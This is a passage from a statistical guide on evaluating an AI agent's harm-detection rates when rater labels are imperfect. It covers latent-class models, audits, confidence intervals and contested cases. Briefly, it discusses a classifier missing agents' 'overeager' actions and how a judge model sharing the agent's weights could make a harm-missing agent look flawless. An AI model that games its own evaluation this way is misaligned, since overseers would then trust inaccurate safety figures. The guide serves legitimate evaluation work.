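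In the second row, the model underestimates the accuracy of the only rater whose mistakes are independent. Walter and Irwig give a similar warning about their X-ray readers. The second reader appeared the least accurate, but the other two may have been making the same mistakes. In the last row, the raters always agree, so the model estimates that they make no errors and leaves the agent's missed-harm rate uncorrected.

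The model reproduces the raters' verdicts exactly in every row, and three raters provide no extra information for testing it. One useful check is to correct the agent's rate separately using each rater's labels, as in the second row. In a reasonably large test set, results as far apart as −0.3% and 24% would reveal the problem. But the check won't reveal the problem if all the raters share mistakes equally.

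Kohli saw the effect with the nine language models whose judgements were worth about two independent votes. On the main dataset, Dawid-Skene labelled 70.7% of items correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On a dataset where models chose the more likely explanation of a story, it labelled 89.5% correctly, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote. The loss from shared errors was small in the first case, but a method that labels items about as well as majority voting can still misjudge the raters' error rates.

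### Why a good fit doesn't settle the matter

A fourth rater lets us test the model's fit, but a model that passes may still be wrong. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong kind of dependence biases the estimated error rates and prevalence. With few diagnostic tests, models that assume different kinds of dependence can fit about equally well while giving different estimates. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, simulated data resembling three real studies and found that fit tests often miss serious dependence at the sample sizes medical researchers typically use.

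Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, under 504 combinations of accuracy, prevalence, dependence and sample size. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent underestimated the miss rates of the two dependent tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for those rates contained the true values only about 18% of the time.

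Fit checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the simulated datasets but rarely located it. They flagged the dependent pair in 10% to 12% of datasets and the two independent tests in 50% to 65%. The model tends to match the pair that agrees most often, which is usually the dependent one, so the poor fit shows up elsewhere. An evaluator who used the check to decide where to add dependence would often add it between the wrong raters.

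Rare patterns of verdicts also make standard fit tests unreliable, because the tests assume larger counts. With three raters and the agent in the running example, 6 of the 16 patterns should each occur fewer than three times in 1,000 cases. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, a study of tests for campylobacter infection, found that standard fit tests rejected correct models anywhere from 0.2% to 11.6% of the time. Van Smeden and colleagues found that a parametric bootstrap improves the test when data are sparse. The evaluator simulates many datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and sees how often chance alone produces a fit as poor as the real one. The bootstrap still can't supply information that the verdicts don't contain.

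### Models that allow for dependence

One way to answer the objection is to model the dependence between raters' errors. The simplest method is to add a term for two raters who are likely to err together, such as two language models from the same family. Four raters form six pairs, and each pair could have one term for shared misses and another for shared wrong flags, which makes 12 possible terms. There are only six spare proportions from which to estimate them, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand which terms are plausible.

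Other models explain shared mistakes by the difficulty of each case. GLAD gives every case a difficulty that affects all the raters, and treats their errors as independent once that difficulty is known. But even the hardest case only reduces a competent rater to guessing, so GLAD can't represent a deployment command that looks harmless and fools almost everyone. A latent trait model can, because it gives each case a hidden value that may push the raters' accuracy below 50%. A multivariate probit model allows a separate correlation for every pair of raters, among both harmful and harmless cases.

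*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compared these last two with the model that assumes independence, using simulations of five medical tests on 300 or 3,000 patients. The table gives the sum of the typical errors in the estimated sensitivities and specificities, in percentage points. Ranges show how this sum varied under different priors. In the "uneven" scenario, some pairs of tests were much more strongly correlated than others.

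| Model | Independent, 300 patients | Independent, 3,000 | Uneven, 300 | Uneven, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.8 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Latent trait | 11.6–13.1 | 3.3–3.8 | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 |
| Multivariate probit | 8.7–14.0 | 3.7–5.3 | 8.8–11.1 | 4.2–6.1 |

The multivariate probit did best overall. With uneven dependence and 3,000 patients, the independence model's 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value 29% of the time. The latent trait model, which medical researchers have used more often, had even more total error than the independence model. It also got worse with more data, because its estimates concentrated more tightly around a pattern of correlations that didn't match the real one.

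The probit model's accuracy depended on its prior. Priors that forced all correlations to be positive gave some of the worst results when the errors were independent. The most accurate versions in the uneven scenario used constraints that suited the simulated correlations. Evaluators don't know the true correlations between their own raters' errors, and few have five verdicts on each of 3,000 cases.

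*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a model from physics to represent dependence between language-model judges as direct links between pairs. These links can capture a shared prompt or a particular shared weakness, which a single difficulty value would miss. But the evaluator still needs evidence that the chosen links are right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review covering tests for a parasitic disease, reports that two common forms of dependence are usually very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

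### Anchoring the model on audited cases

A more dependable solution is to find out the true status of some cases. An audited case enters the likelihood only through the explanation the audit confirmed. In the EM algorithm, step 2 leaves its probability at 0% or 100%. Audited cases show directly how often raters err together, so the model no longer has to infer this from agreement. Albert and Dodd studied this approach in a follow-up paper. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), knowing the true status of even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

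A small audit can expose the wrong flags that raters share, which distort the missed-harm rate the most. In the running example with half of all three raters' mistakes shared, the raters unanimously flag about 103 cases. The fitted model implies that practically all of them are harmful, but 22 or 23 are harmless. An expert who reread a random 20 of the 103 would find about four harmless cases, with a chance below 1% of finding none.

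Harms that all three raters miss take more work to find. The three raters agree that about 817 cases are harmless, but five of those are harmful. The expert would have to reread about 370 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five. Planting known harms takes less work but shows only whether raters overlook harms like the planted ones.

The sampling rules described earlier also apply to this audit. An auditor who reads the same incomplete record as the raters may misread the same misleading commands, and the model would then treat their shared mistake as true.

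Most evaluations should therefore base the main estimate on audited labels and use the latent-class model as a check. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, shared labeling mistakes are a likely cause, and the audited estimate is more trustworthy. An evaluator who has only the model's estimates should report them under several plausible assumptions about how labeling errors depend on each other, because no fit test can show which assumption is right.

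### When no fact settles a case

All these methods assume that every case is either harmful or harmless. That is reasonable for the deployment program that overwrote a source file, since anyone can compare the files, but less reasonable for the agent that sent customers' contact details to a marketing agency with the user's permission. Raters agree on what that agent did but disagree on what counts as harmful.

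Pullin and colleagues aim to estimate an item's true class only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", but the model assigns classes whether or not that condition holds. It finds the two groups that best explain the pattern of agreement and counts each rater's departures from them as errors. The psychiatrist who gave low marks to any chatbot that failed to remind users it was an AI applied a clear standard consistently. If the rest of the panel were more lenient, the model would give this psychiatrist a high rate of wrong flags. If most of the panel had shared the stricter standard, it would instead count the lenient raters as having missed harm. In either case, "true status" would mean little more than the standard most common among the chosen raters.

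Adding raters pushes the model's estimate toward 0% or 100% even when opinion stays divided, because the model treats disagreement as random error. Suppose 100 people with the error rates of the running example judge a case. The model's probability of harm is close to zero if 40 of them flag it, 98% if 45 do, and close to 100% if 60 do. Raters with those error rates would almost never split so evenly, so such a split suggests that they hold different standards.

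A probability of 79% can therefore mean that the raters lack a fact, or that they have all the facts and disagree about the rule. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* concludes that researchers need a clear definition of the disease before they can interpret such estimates. Evaluators likewise need a written rule for when intervention is warranted before they can count it as a mistake when a rater disagrees with the model's answer.

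## Confidence intervals that include label uncertainty

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. The ordinary interval for an error rate accounts only for chance in which cases were selected for the test set, and is calculated as if every label were correct. With one rater per case, the running example has 135 "warranted" labels and a reported missed-harm rate of 36%, with an ordinary interval of 28% to 44%. The true rate is 5%, well outside that interval. Testing the agent on 10,000 cases instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval to 33%–39% and make the wrong figure look more certain.

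In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a model judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and used its verdicts to estimate another model's accuracy. The ordinary confidence interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. They then estimated the judge's error rates from 200 human-labelled answers and built an interval that also allowed for the uncertainty in those estimates. This interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

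### What the interval should allow for

The result depends on the choice of rater as well as the choice of cases, and sometimes the rater matters more. If the rater in the running example had wrongly flagged 2% of harmless cases instead of 5%, the reported missed-harm rate would have been about 20%. With 8% wrongly flagged, it would have been about 46%. Both rates fall outside the ordinary confidence interval.

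An evaluator can correct for a rater's systematic labeling errors only as accurately as an audit has measured them. The audit covers a limited number of cases, so its estimates of the rater's error rates have their own confidence intervals.

The correction also assumes that the agent and the raters err independently, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias if they don't. When all three raters in the earlier example shared half of their mistakes, the latent-class correction gave a missed-harm rate of 24% instead of 5%. More cases would have produced a narrower interval around 24%.

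### The full interval for the running example

The correction formula for missed harm is easier to follow here in a rearranged form, where *b* is the rate at which raters wrongly flag harmless cases:

corrected missed-harm rate = (apparent misses − *b* × cases the agent let through) / ("warranted" labels − *b* × all cases)

With *b* at 5%, this is (48.6 − 44.4) / (135 − 50), or about 4.3 out of 85, which gives 5%.

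Suppose the 5% comes from an audit of 200 harmless cases, ten of which the rater wrongly flagged. The 95% interval for *b* is then 2.7% to 9.0%. The corrected missed-harm rate is about 23% when *b* is 2.7%, zero when *b* is about 5.5%, and −69% when *b* is 9.0%. A rate can't be negative, so if the other figures and the independence assumption are right, *b* is at most about 5.5% and the corrected rate is between 0% and about 23%. Even with no other source of error, about four in ten audits of this size would by chance produce an estimate of *b* high enough to make the corrected rate negative.

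The table also includes the uncertainty about which cases entered the test set. The last row is approximate because it combines the two sources of uncertainty as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| What the interval allows for | Estimate | 95% interval for missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases, with labels treated as correct | 36% | 28% to 44% |
| Choice of cases, with *b* known to be exactly 5% | 5% | 0% to 18% |
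| Uncertainty about *b* alone | 5% | 0% to 23% |
| Both | 5% | 0% to 27% |

The full interval contains the true rate, but it can't distinguish an excellent agent from one that misses a quarter of all harms.

Most of this uncertainty arises because harms are rare. If half of the cases were harmful, the same audit would give a corrected missed-harm rate between 0.2% and about 7%, because there would be few wrong flags compared with real harms.

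The false-alarm rate is much less sensitive to uncertainty about rater errors. Its ordinary confidence interval is 2.1% to 4.4%, which just excludes the true 2%. Correcting the rate requires an estimate of how often raters overlook harms. If they had overlooked 5 of 50 audited harmful cases, they could be overlooking anywhere from 4% to 21% of harms. Across that range, the corrected false-alarm rate would vary only between 0.4% and 2.6%. Including uncertainty from the choice of cases would widen this to between 0% and about 3.4%.

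### Which extra labels help most

Even if the evaluator audited 1,000 harmless cases instead of 200, the full interval for missed harm would still run from 0% to about 22%. If the evaluator knew that raters wrongly flag exactly 5% of harmless cases on average, the number wrongly flagged in this test set could still easily be anywhere from 32 to 58. That variation is much larger than the number of harms the agent misses, which is only about five.

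Rereading all 135 "warranted" cases, as recommended earlier, is far more useful because it finds the actual wrong flags. If that second reading is accurate, the interval shrinks to about 2% to 12%, almost as narrow as the 2% to 11% we would get from knowing the true status of all 1,000 cases. The second reading also takes less work than the audit, which would have required reading about 222 random cases to find 200 harmless ones.

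If the aim is to estimate prevalence, the evaluator needs both of the rater's error rates. Lee and colleagues derive the division of audited cases that gives the shortest interval for such an overall share, when the rater is fairly accurate:

audited harmless cases / audited harmful cases = (1 / share labelled "warranted" − 1) × √(wrong-flag rate / overlooking rate)

In the running example, the ratio of harmless to harmful cases is 6.4 × 0.71, or about 4.5, so an audit of 200 cases should include about 164 harmless and 36 harmful ones. They suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten cases of each kind, to get rough error rates for the formula. But auditing harmful cases wouldn't narrow the interval for the missed-harm rate, because that correction doesn't use the overlooking rate.

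### Bootstrapping cases and raters

A bootstrap estimates how much a result could vary. The evaluator draws many artificial datasets at random from the real one and recalculates the result on each.

1. Draw as many cases as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. Keep each case's verdicts and the agent's decision together.
2. Draw the raters in the same way, and keep only the verdicts of the drawn raters on the drawn cases.
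3. Draw the audited cases separately, following the sampling rules of the original audit.
4. Estimate the raters' error rates again, or refit the latent-class model, and correct the agent's rates.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Refitting in step 4 matters because an evaluator who keeps the original error rates throughout would leave out the uncertainty about them.

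If several cases come from one agent session, the evaluator should draw whole sessions rather than individual cases, since actions in the same session tend to resemble each other. Repeated measurements can also shift the estimate itself. In a hospital study of stroke-detection software, some patients had more than one scan. The software detected 59.2% of strokes across all scans but 53.6% when the researchers used only each patient's first scan.

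The pigeonhole bootstrap draws raters and cases separately. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, shows why drawing individual verdicts isn't enough. Suppose 40 raters give 75 verdicts each, so that each of 1,000 cases gets three. Drawing individual verdicts would capture only about 1/75 of the variance from differences between raters, while drawing raters and cases separately would overstate it by less than 3%.

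The pigeonhole method is mildly conservative, as Owen describes it, only when each rater and each case has many verdicts. With three verdicts per case, Owen's formula overstates the variance due to differences between cases by two thirds and triples the variance due to random inconsistency. The interval could then be up to 1.7 times as wide as it should be. An earlier proof, which Owen cites, established that no exact alternative exists. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two factors, which would suit an evaluation whose labels also vary with the version of the instructions.

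These results concern averages. The pigeonhole method can go wrong with a Dawid-Skene model, because a rater drawn twice appears as two raters who always agree, and the model estimates accuracy from agreement. With three raters, 78% of resamples include at least one rater more than once. An evaluator with so few raters should resample only the cases and state that the interval applies only to those raters.

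A bootstrap also fails when the relevant count is zero. If the agent missed none of 100 audited harms, every artificial dataset would contain no misses, so the interval would be 0% to 0%. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

### Using a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian analysis avoids impossible rates by restricting them to between 0% and 100%. The evaluator chooses a prior for the prevalence, the raters' error rates and the agent's error rates, then combines it with the likelihood of the observed verdicts and audit results. A computer draws many sets of values from the resulting posterior, which gives more weight to values that fit both the prior and the data. The middle 95% of the drawn missed-harm rates form a 95% credible interval.

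This method works well with small counts and can include earlier evidence about the raters. In the running example, though, a prior that treated all missed-harm rates as equally likely would give an estimate well above 5%, because the data are compatible with rates up to about 27% and the posterior includes no negative rates to offset those high values.

The prior should be centred near the truth, but it doesn't have to be narrow. The editorial *Quantifying and Addressing Bias Associated With Imperfect Observation Processes in Epidemiological Studies* describes a study of tuberculosis tests in British badgers that reached this conclusion. A prior based on a few audited cases is therefore safer than a precise figure taken from another project.

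Without any audited cases, the posterior may be too wide to use. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated a latent-class analysis of a cattle test in two populations with different prevalence. Estimating a detection rate of 70% to within about five percentage points took roughly 50,000 samples.

### Simulating plausible label errors

When an evaluator has no audit and only one final label per case, a simpler option is to simulate plausible label error rates, which epidemiologists call probabilistic bias analysis. The evaluator draws a pair of rater error rates from chosen distributions, uses them to correct the agent's rates, and repeats this thousands of times. Each round should also resample the cases, because otherwise the results leave out the uncertainty from the choice of cases.

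Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the stroke software in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*. Two radiologists read each of 1,419 brain scans and settled their disagreements together. The final diagnosis also drew on later scans and the patient's progress where available. The software flagged 119 of the 201 scans with a diagnosed stroke, a detection rate of 59.2% (ordinary interval 52.1% to 66.1%). It flagged only 2 of the other 1,218. The dataset didn't include the radiologists' separate verdicts, so the researchers couldn't estimate the radiologists' error rates from their disagreements.

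They instead assumed that the diagnosis detects about 92% of strokes and correctly clears about 98% of scans without a stroke. They represented their uncertainty about these two proportions with Beta distributions, using Beta(92, 8) for the first and Beta(196, 4) for the second. They drew 50,000 pairs of values from these distributions, used each pair to correct the table of results, and discarded any pair that produced a negative number of scans.

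Only 15 of the 50,000 pairs remained. They gave a median corrected detection rate of 65.6%, with a 95% interval of 60.7% to 77.6%. The limits of that interval are practically the lowest and highest of the 15 values. Halil and colleagues describe the result as exploratory and rely more on a second calculation with nine fixed combinations of error rates. Six of these were impossible, and the other three gave detection rates from 59.6% to 72.8%.

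So few draws were kept because there were only two apparent false alarms. If the diagnosis had missed 8% of strokes, or about 17, the software should have flagged roughly ten of them, and each would have counted as a false alarm. Halil and colleagues conclude that the diagnosis must detect more than about 98.3% of strokes.

That conclusion follows only if the software and the doctors err independently. If both missed the same faint strokes, the diagnosis could be much less accurate without producing extra false alarms. Later scans would have revealed some of these strokes, but not every patient had a later scan. When a simulation rejects 99.97% of its draws, the evaluator should question the independence assumption as well as the chosen error rates.

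Discarding impossible draws can also bias the estimate. In the running example, about two in five draws would give a negative missed-harm rate. The remaining draws would mostly have low values of *b*, and their median missed-harm rate would be around 11%, twice the true rate. The share of discarded draws and the result with all draws kept should therefore appear beside the interval.

According to *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, which used a similar simulation to correct infection counts, the simulation differs from a Bayesian analysis because it doesn't use a likelihood to update the assumed error rates. The two methods give nearly identical results when the data contain little information about those rates. In the stroke study, the data ruled out almost all of the assumed values, so a full Bayesian analysis would have been better.

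### More cases or more raters

An evaluator with a fixed budget must choose between labelling more cases and getting more verdicts on each. In the running example, 3,000 verdicts could cover 3,000 cases once or 1,000 cases three times. Single verdicts give a reported missed-harm rate of 36%, with an ordinary interval of 31% to 41%. Three verdicts per case, combined by majority vote, give 10.9%, with an interval of 6% to 18%. Extra raters are more useful here because label errors distort the rate far more than the choice of cases does.

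When the aim is to rank systems, labeling more cases may be better than labeling each case more than once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Raters' mistakes matter less in a ranking if they affect every system about equally.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against varied human responses, and found that the best way to divide ratings between more cases and more responses per case depends on the measure. More cases worked better when the measure counted how often one model beat the other. For the average distance between a model's score and the human one, more responses per case worked better, probably because that measure needs an accurate human average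 for each case. Even with 1,000 cases, detecting a difference between the models with this measure required at least 25 raters per case.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, allowing for each rater's habits further increased the total budget needed for a significant result. On a dataset of toxic comments, it raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20.

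Model judges can replace some human verdicts if the estimate combines both. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model rate every case and people rate a random sample, then using the human ratings to correct the model's average. If the model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ones, 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings are as precise as 200 human reviews. With only 400 model ratings, the evaluator needs 100 human reviews for the same precision. The evaluator always needs at least 60, however many model ratings there are. The method treats the human ratings as correct, so it doesn't remove the uncertainty about human mistakes.

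Kim also recommends having people review more of the cases where the model predicts their ratings poorly. This usually saves little compared with spreading reviews evenly, at most 13% in the examples.

An inaccurate judge may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to measure a judge's error rates with using the same labels to estimate the result directly. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for the first approach to be more precise, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition for greater precision, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

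### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator may know roughly how often raters err but not how their errors overlap with the agent's. Worst-case bounds then give the lowest and highest true rates compatible with the observed counts. Obradović (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds for this situation in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*.

In the running example, the rater labeled 135 cases "warranted", but 45 of them were actually harmless. The agent intervened in 86.4 of the 135 on average. In the worst case, it intervened in all 45 harmless cases and missed the ten harms that the rater overlooked, so it caught only 41.4 of the 100 harms. In the best case, all 86.4 interventions were in harmful cases and the agent also caught the ten overlooked harms, for a total of 96.4. The true missed-harm rate is therefore between 3.6% and 58.6%.

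The total number of interventions is fixed, so an agent that caught fewer harms must have raised more false alarms. The lower limit of 3.6% for the missed-harm rate corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, and the upper limit of 58.6% corresponds to 8.0%. If the evaluator knows the rater's error rates only within a range, they can find the overall limits by repeating the calculation for every pair of error rates in that range. Sampling uncertainty widens the limits further.

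The bounds can be much narrower when the reference makes only one kind of mistake. Obradović studied a rapid COVID-19 test that developers had compared with laboratory PCR. The often-quoted rates of missed infection were 8.3% in interim results and 15.4% in final ones. If PCR misses 10% of infections and never wrongly reports one, the rapid test's true rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The rapid test was positive for so few people with negative PCR results that it can't have caught most of the infections PCR missed.

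The same method, applied to the stroke study, gives a different result from the simulation. If the diagnosis detects 92% of strokes and correctly clears 98% of other scans, the software's true detection rate is between 49% and 63%. It could therefore be lower than the reported 59.2%, whereas every result Halil and colleagues kept was higher.

Extra assumptions narrow the bounds, but the narrower bounds may exclude the true rate. One such assumption is that whenever the rater is wrong, the agent is at least as likely to be wrong as right. This is plausible when the rater and agent see the same incomplete record. In the running example the assumption is false, and using it would raise the lower limit for the missed-harm rate from 3.6% to 31%.

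### The interval for the 52 overeager actions

Anthropic published the 17% missed-harm rate for its 52 overeager actions without a confidence interval. If the classifier missed nine of them, the ordinary interval is about 9% to 30%. Nine is approximate because not every published rate matches a whole number of actions. For example, the fast first pass missed a reported 6.6%, but three out of 52 is 5.8% and four is 7.7%. The rates may be averages over repeated runs, which would measure the classifier's behaviour on these 52 actions more precisely but wouldn't add new actions to the sample.

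Nobody outside the company can estimate how many of the 52 labels are wrong, but suppose that users had in fact authorised three of the actions. If the classifier had allowed all three, the corrected rate would be 6 out of 49, or 12%. If it had blocked all three, the rate would be 9 out of 49, or 18%. Adding sampling uncertainty to both gives an overall range of about 6% to 31%.

Three wrong labels therefore add little to an interval that is already wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 52 actions, so collecting new ones would help more than rereading these. This analysis does not account for overeager actions that nobody noticed.

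### Comparing two agents

The difference between two agents' rates can be more certain than either rate. Suppose a second agent in the running example misses 15% of harms and also has a 2% false-alarm rate. Its reported missed-harm rate is 43%, versus 36% for the first agent. If both agents are tested on the same cases with the same labels, the corrected difference is 10 percentage points. It stays between 8 and 11 points for every value of *b* in the audit's interval, because the same wrong flags count against both agents.

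The choice of cases adds more uncertainty. If the two agents err independently, the interval for the first agent's advantage is about 1 to 19 points, which only just excludes zero. The evaluator should calculate this interval from the cases on which the agents made different decisions. Checking whether the agents' separate intervals overlap would ignore that both agents were scored on the same cases and labels.

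The cancellation fails if one agent tends to make the same mistakes as the rater. An agent with the first agent's true error rates would appear 16 points better than the first if the rater shared all its mistakes.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when model judges marked two small models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But when Fiedler corrected both scores with one set of error rates for the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma came out 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, so one set of error rates couldn't suit both models. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

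Fiedler recommends checking how well the judge discriminates for each model, measured as one minus the sum of the judge's two error rates. A clear difference between the models rules out a shared correction, but a shared correction can mislead even when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the interval for this difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval of 3 to 16 points.

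Occasionally a comparison needs no labels. Mattner and Mattner (2010), in *Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test*, compared two tests for a gut infection on 256 samples. Only the second test was positive for 20 samples, and only the first was positive for 4. If the second test raised no more false alarms than the first, and at most 15% of samples were infected, then the second test detected at least 21 percentage points more of the infections. An agent that intervenes more often usually raises more false alarms, so an evaluator would have to audit its extra interventions before relying on this argument.

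### What to report

The corrected interval belongs beside the ordinary one, together with the label error rates behind it and their source. Readers also need to know which kinds of uncertainty each interval includes and whether the calculation assumes independent errors. For the running example, a report could read:

The reported missed-harm rate is 36% (95% interval 28% to 44%, allowing only for the choice of cases). The corrected rate is 5% (0% to 27%, also allowing for uncertainty in the rater's wrong-flag rate). The correction assumes that the agent and the rater err independently, and uses a wrong-flag rate of 5%, from an audit in which the rater flagged 10 of 200 harmless cases. Without the independence assumption, the missed-harm rate could be as low as 4% or as high as 59%, even if the rater wrongly flags exactly 5% of harmless cases and overlooks exactly 10% of harmful ones. On the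 same cases and labels, a second agent's missed-harm rate was 10 percentage points higher (1 to 19). This difference remains at every wrong-flag rate in the audit's interval, but could disappear if either agent shares the rater's mistakes.

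## Reporting contested and clear-cut cases separately

No correction can supply a right answer where raters disagree about the standard itself. An evaluator can instead separate *clear-cut* cases, on which competent raters agree, from *contested* cases, on which they disagree, using a rule set before scoring the agent. The evaluator then calculates the missed-harm and false-alarm rates from the clear-cut cases only and reports separate figures for the contested ones.

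### Sorting the cases before scoring the agent

An evaluator who has already seen the results may be tempted to call the agent's errors debatable. In the running example, the agent misses only five harms. Moving those five cases into the contested group would cut its missed-harm rate to zero while adding only 0.5% of the test set to that group.

The raters who sort the cases also have to be independent of the agent. Suppose a case is clear-cut only if all three raters agree, and one of them is the model that powers the agent. If the model judges cases the same way it acts on them, it will vote against intervention in every case where the agent ignored a harm. None of those cases can then be a clear-cut harm, so the clear-cut missed-harm rate will be zero however bad the agent is. Using another model from the same family would reduce this effect but probably not remove it, since such models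 often make the same mistakes.

Readers need to know how many cases fell into each group, how many raters read each case and how their votes split. A missed-harm rate of 1% on clear-cut cases is much less reassuring if 40% of the test set was contested.

The contested and clear-cut groups should also contain the same cases for every agent in a comparison. This is easy when raters judge the situation, for example whether a command warrants intervention. When they judge what the agent did, each agent has its own contested cases, and an agent that gives vague answers may have fewer failures in its clear-cut group.

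### Choosing a rule

The simplest rule is unanimity, which makes a case contested if any rater dissents. But a single rater's mistake can then make a case contested, so the contested group grows as raters are added. A more forgiving rule counts a case as contested only if the vote falls within a band around an even split. With five raters, for instance, the evaluator could treat three-to-two votes as contested and four-to-one votes as clear-cut. The band should be based on the votes themselves rather than on case probabilities from a latent-class model, because the model treats disagreement as random error.

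Another option is to let raters answer that either response is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the problems that arise when raters must choose one. If 60% of them say that intervention was warranted, it may be that 60% are sure it was and 40% are sure it wasn't. But all of them could also think both responses are defensible, with 60% happening to choose intervention. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows that infinitely many patterns of opinion can produce the same forced answers, so collecting more forced answers doesn't help distinguish them.

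This matters when an evaluator picks a model to replace human raters, because people and models may break such ties differently. Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing a judge across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the judge chosen for its agreement with forced answers performed 31% worse than the one chosen by their own method. The dataset in the earlier version's toxicity experiment held only one answer per rater, so the researchers had to assume how often raters would have accepted a second.

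Adding a "maybe" option can also save work. In their simulations, one rating per case with the option worked about as well for selecting judges as three ratings without it. The instructions have to say that raters must choose "maybe" whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise some will use it for any case they find difficult.

With this option, a case can count as contested when enough raters accept each of the two answers. A rater who says "either" counts towards both. If the threshold is two of three raters, a plain two-to-one vote is clear-cut, because only one rater accepts the losing answer.

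The table applies four rules to the running example, in which no case is truly debatable and all disagreement comes from rater error. It assumes that nobody chooses "either" by mistake.

| Rule | Contested cases | Harms left in the clear-cut group (of 100) | Clear-cut missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters, unanimity | 15.5% | 73 | 5.1% |
| Five raters, unanimity | 24.5% | 59 | 5.0% |
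| Five raters, three-to-two votes contested | 2.8% | 92 | 5.0% |
| Three raters, at least two accept each answer | 0% | 100 | 10.9% |

The five-rater band does best here because it leaves few cases contested and its clear-cut labels are almost all correct, but it takes 5,000 verdicts. The last rule leaves every two-to-one vote in the clear-cut group, including those where two raters wrongly flagged a harmless case, so its missed-harm rate is the same as for an ordinary majority vote. An evaluator using it would also overlook a lone rater's considered minority view. With only three raters, unanimity is the better choice if the evaluator then examines the split cases more closely.

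### What five radiologists' votes reveal

The best evidence for reporting the groups separately comes from medicine. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays from a public dataset. Five radiologists had judged whether each X-ray showed each of nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The researchers scored three other radiologists and four AI models against it.

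The other radiologists were right 95% of the time on average when the five had all agreed, but 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The radiologists were equally skilled in both groups of cases, so a single pooled accuracy would depend heavily on how many split cases the test set contained.

The gap between experts and models changed too. These are the results for spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

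| Vote of the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to nil | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |
| Four to one | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| Three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 21 points |

An evaluator who saw only the split cases might conclude that the model was nearly as good as a radiologist. The pooled figure in this example still shows a large gap because most of the X-rays were clear-cut.

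For enlarged hearts, the pooled figure looks more misleading. Gemini 3's F1 score was close to the radiologists' overall (0.66 against 0.68) but half theirs on the unanimous cases (0.35 against 0.70). Only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, though, so a few images could account for the difference. Accuracy, which counts all 162, was 91% for the model and 98% for the radiologists, about the same gap as in the full set.

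Split cases can also reverse a comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on cases decided by three-to-two votes, but Gemini 3 did better on unanimous cases.

Elangovan and colleagues found the same narrowing in about 200,000 breast-cancer screenings, where an AI system's accuracy was 42 points below doctors' on agreed cases and 25 points below on disputed ones. This evidence is weaker because they drew the "doctor's" answers at random from the verdicts used to set the labels, rather than scoring an independent doctor.

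### The coin-toss model

Elangovan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. If a share *p* of experts gave the majority answer on a case, they assume that the next expert will also give it with probability *p*. Each verdict is then like the toss of a weighted coin, and over *N* such cases:

expected accuracy = *p*

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

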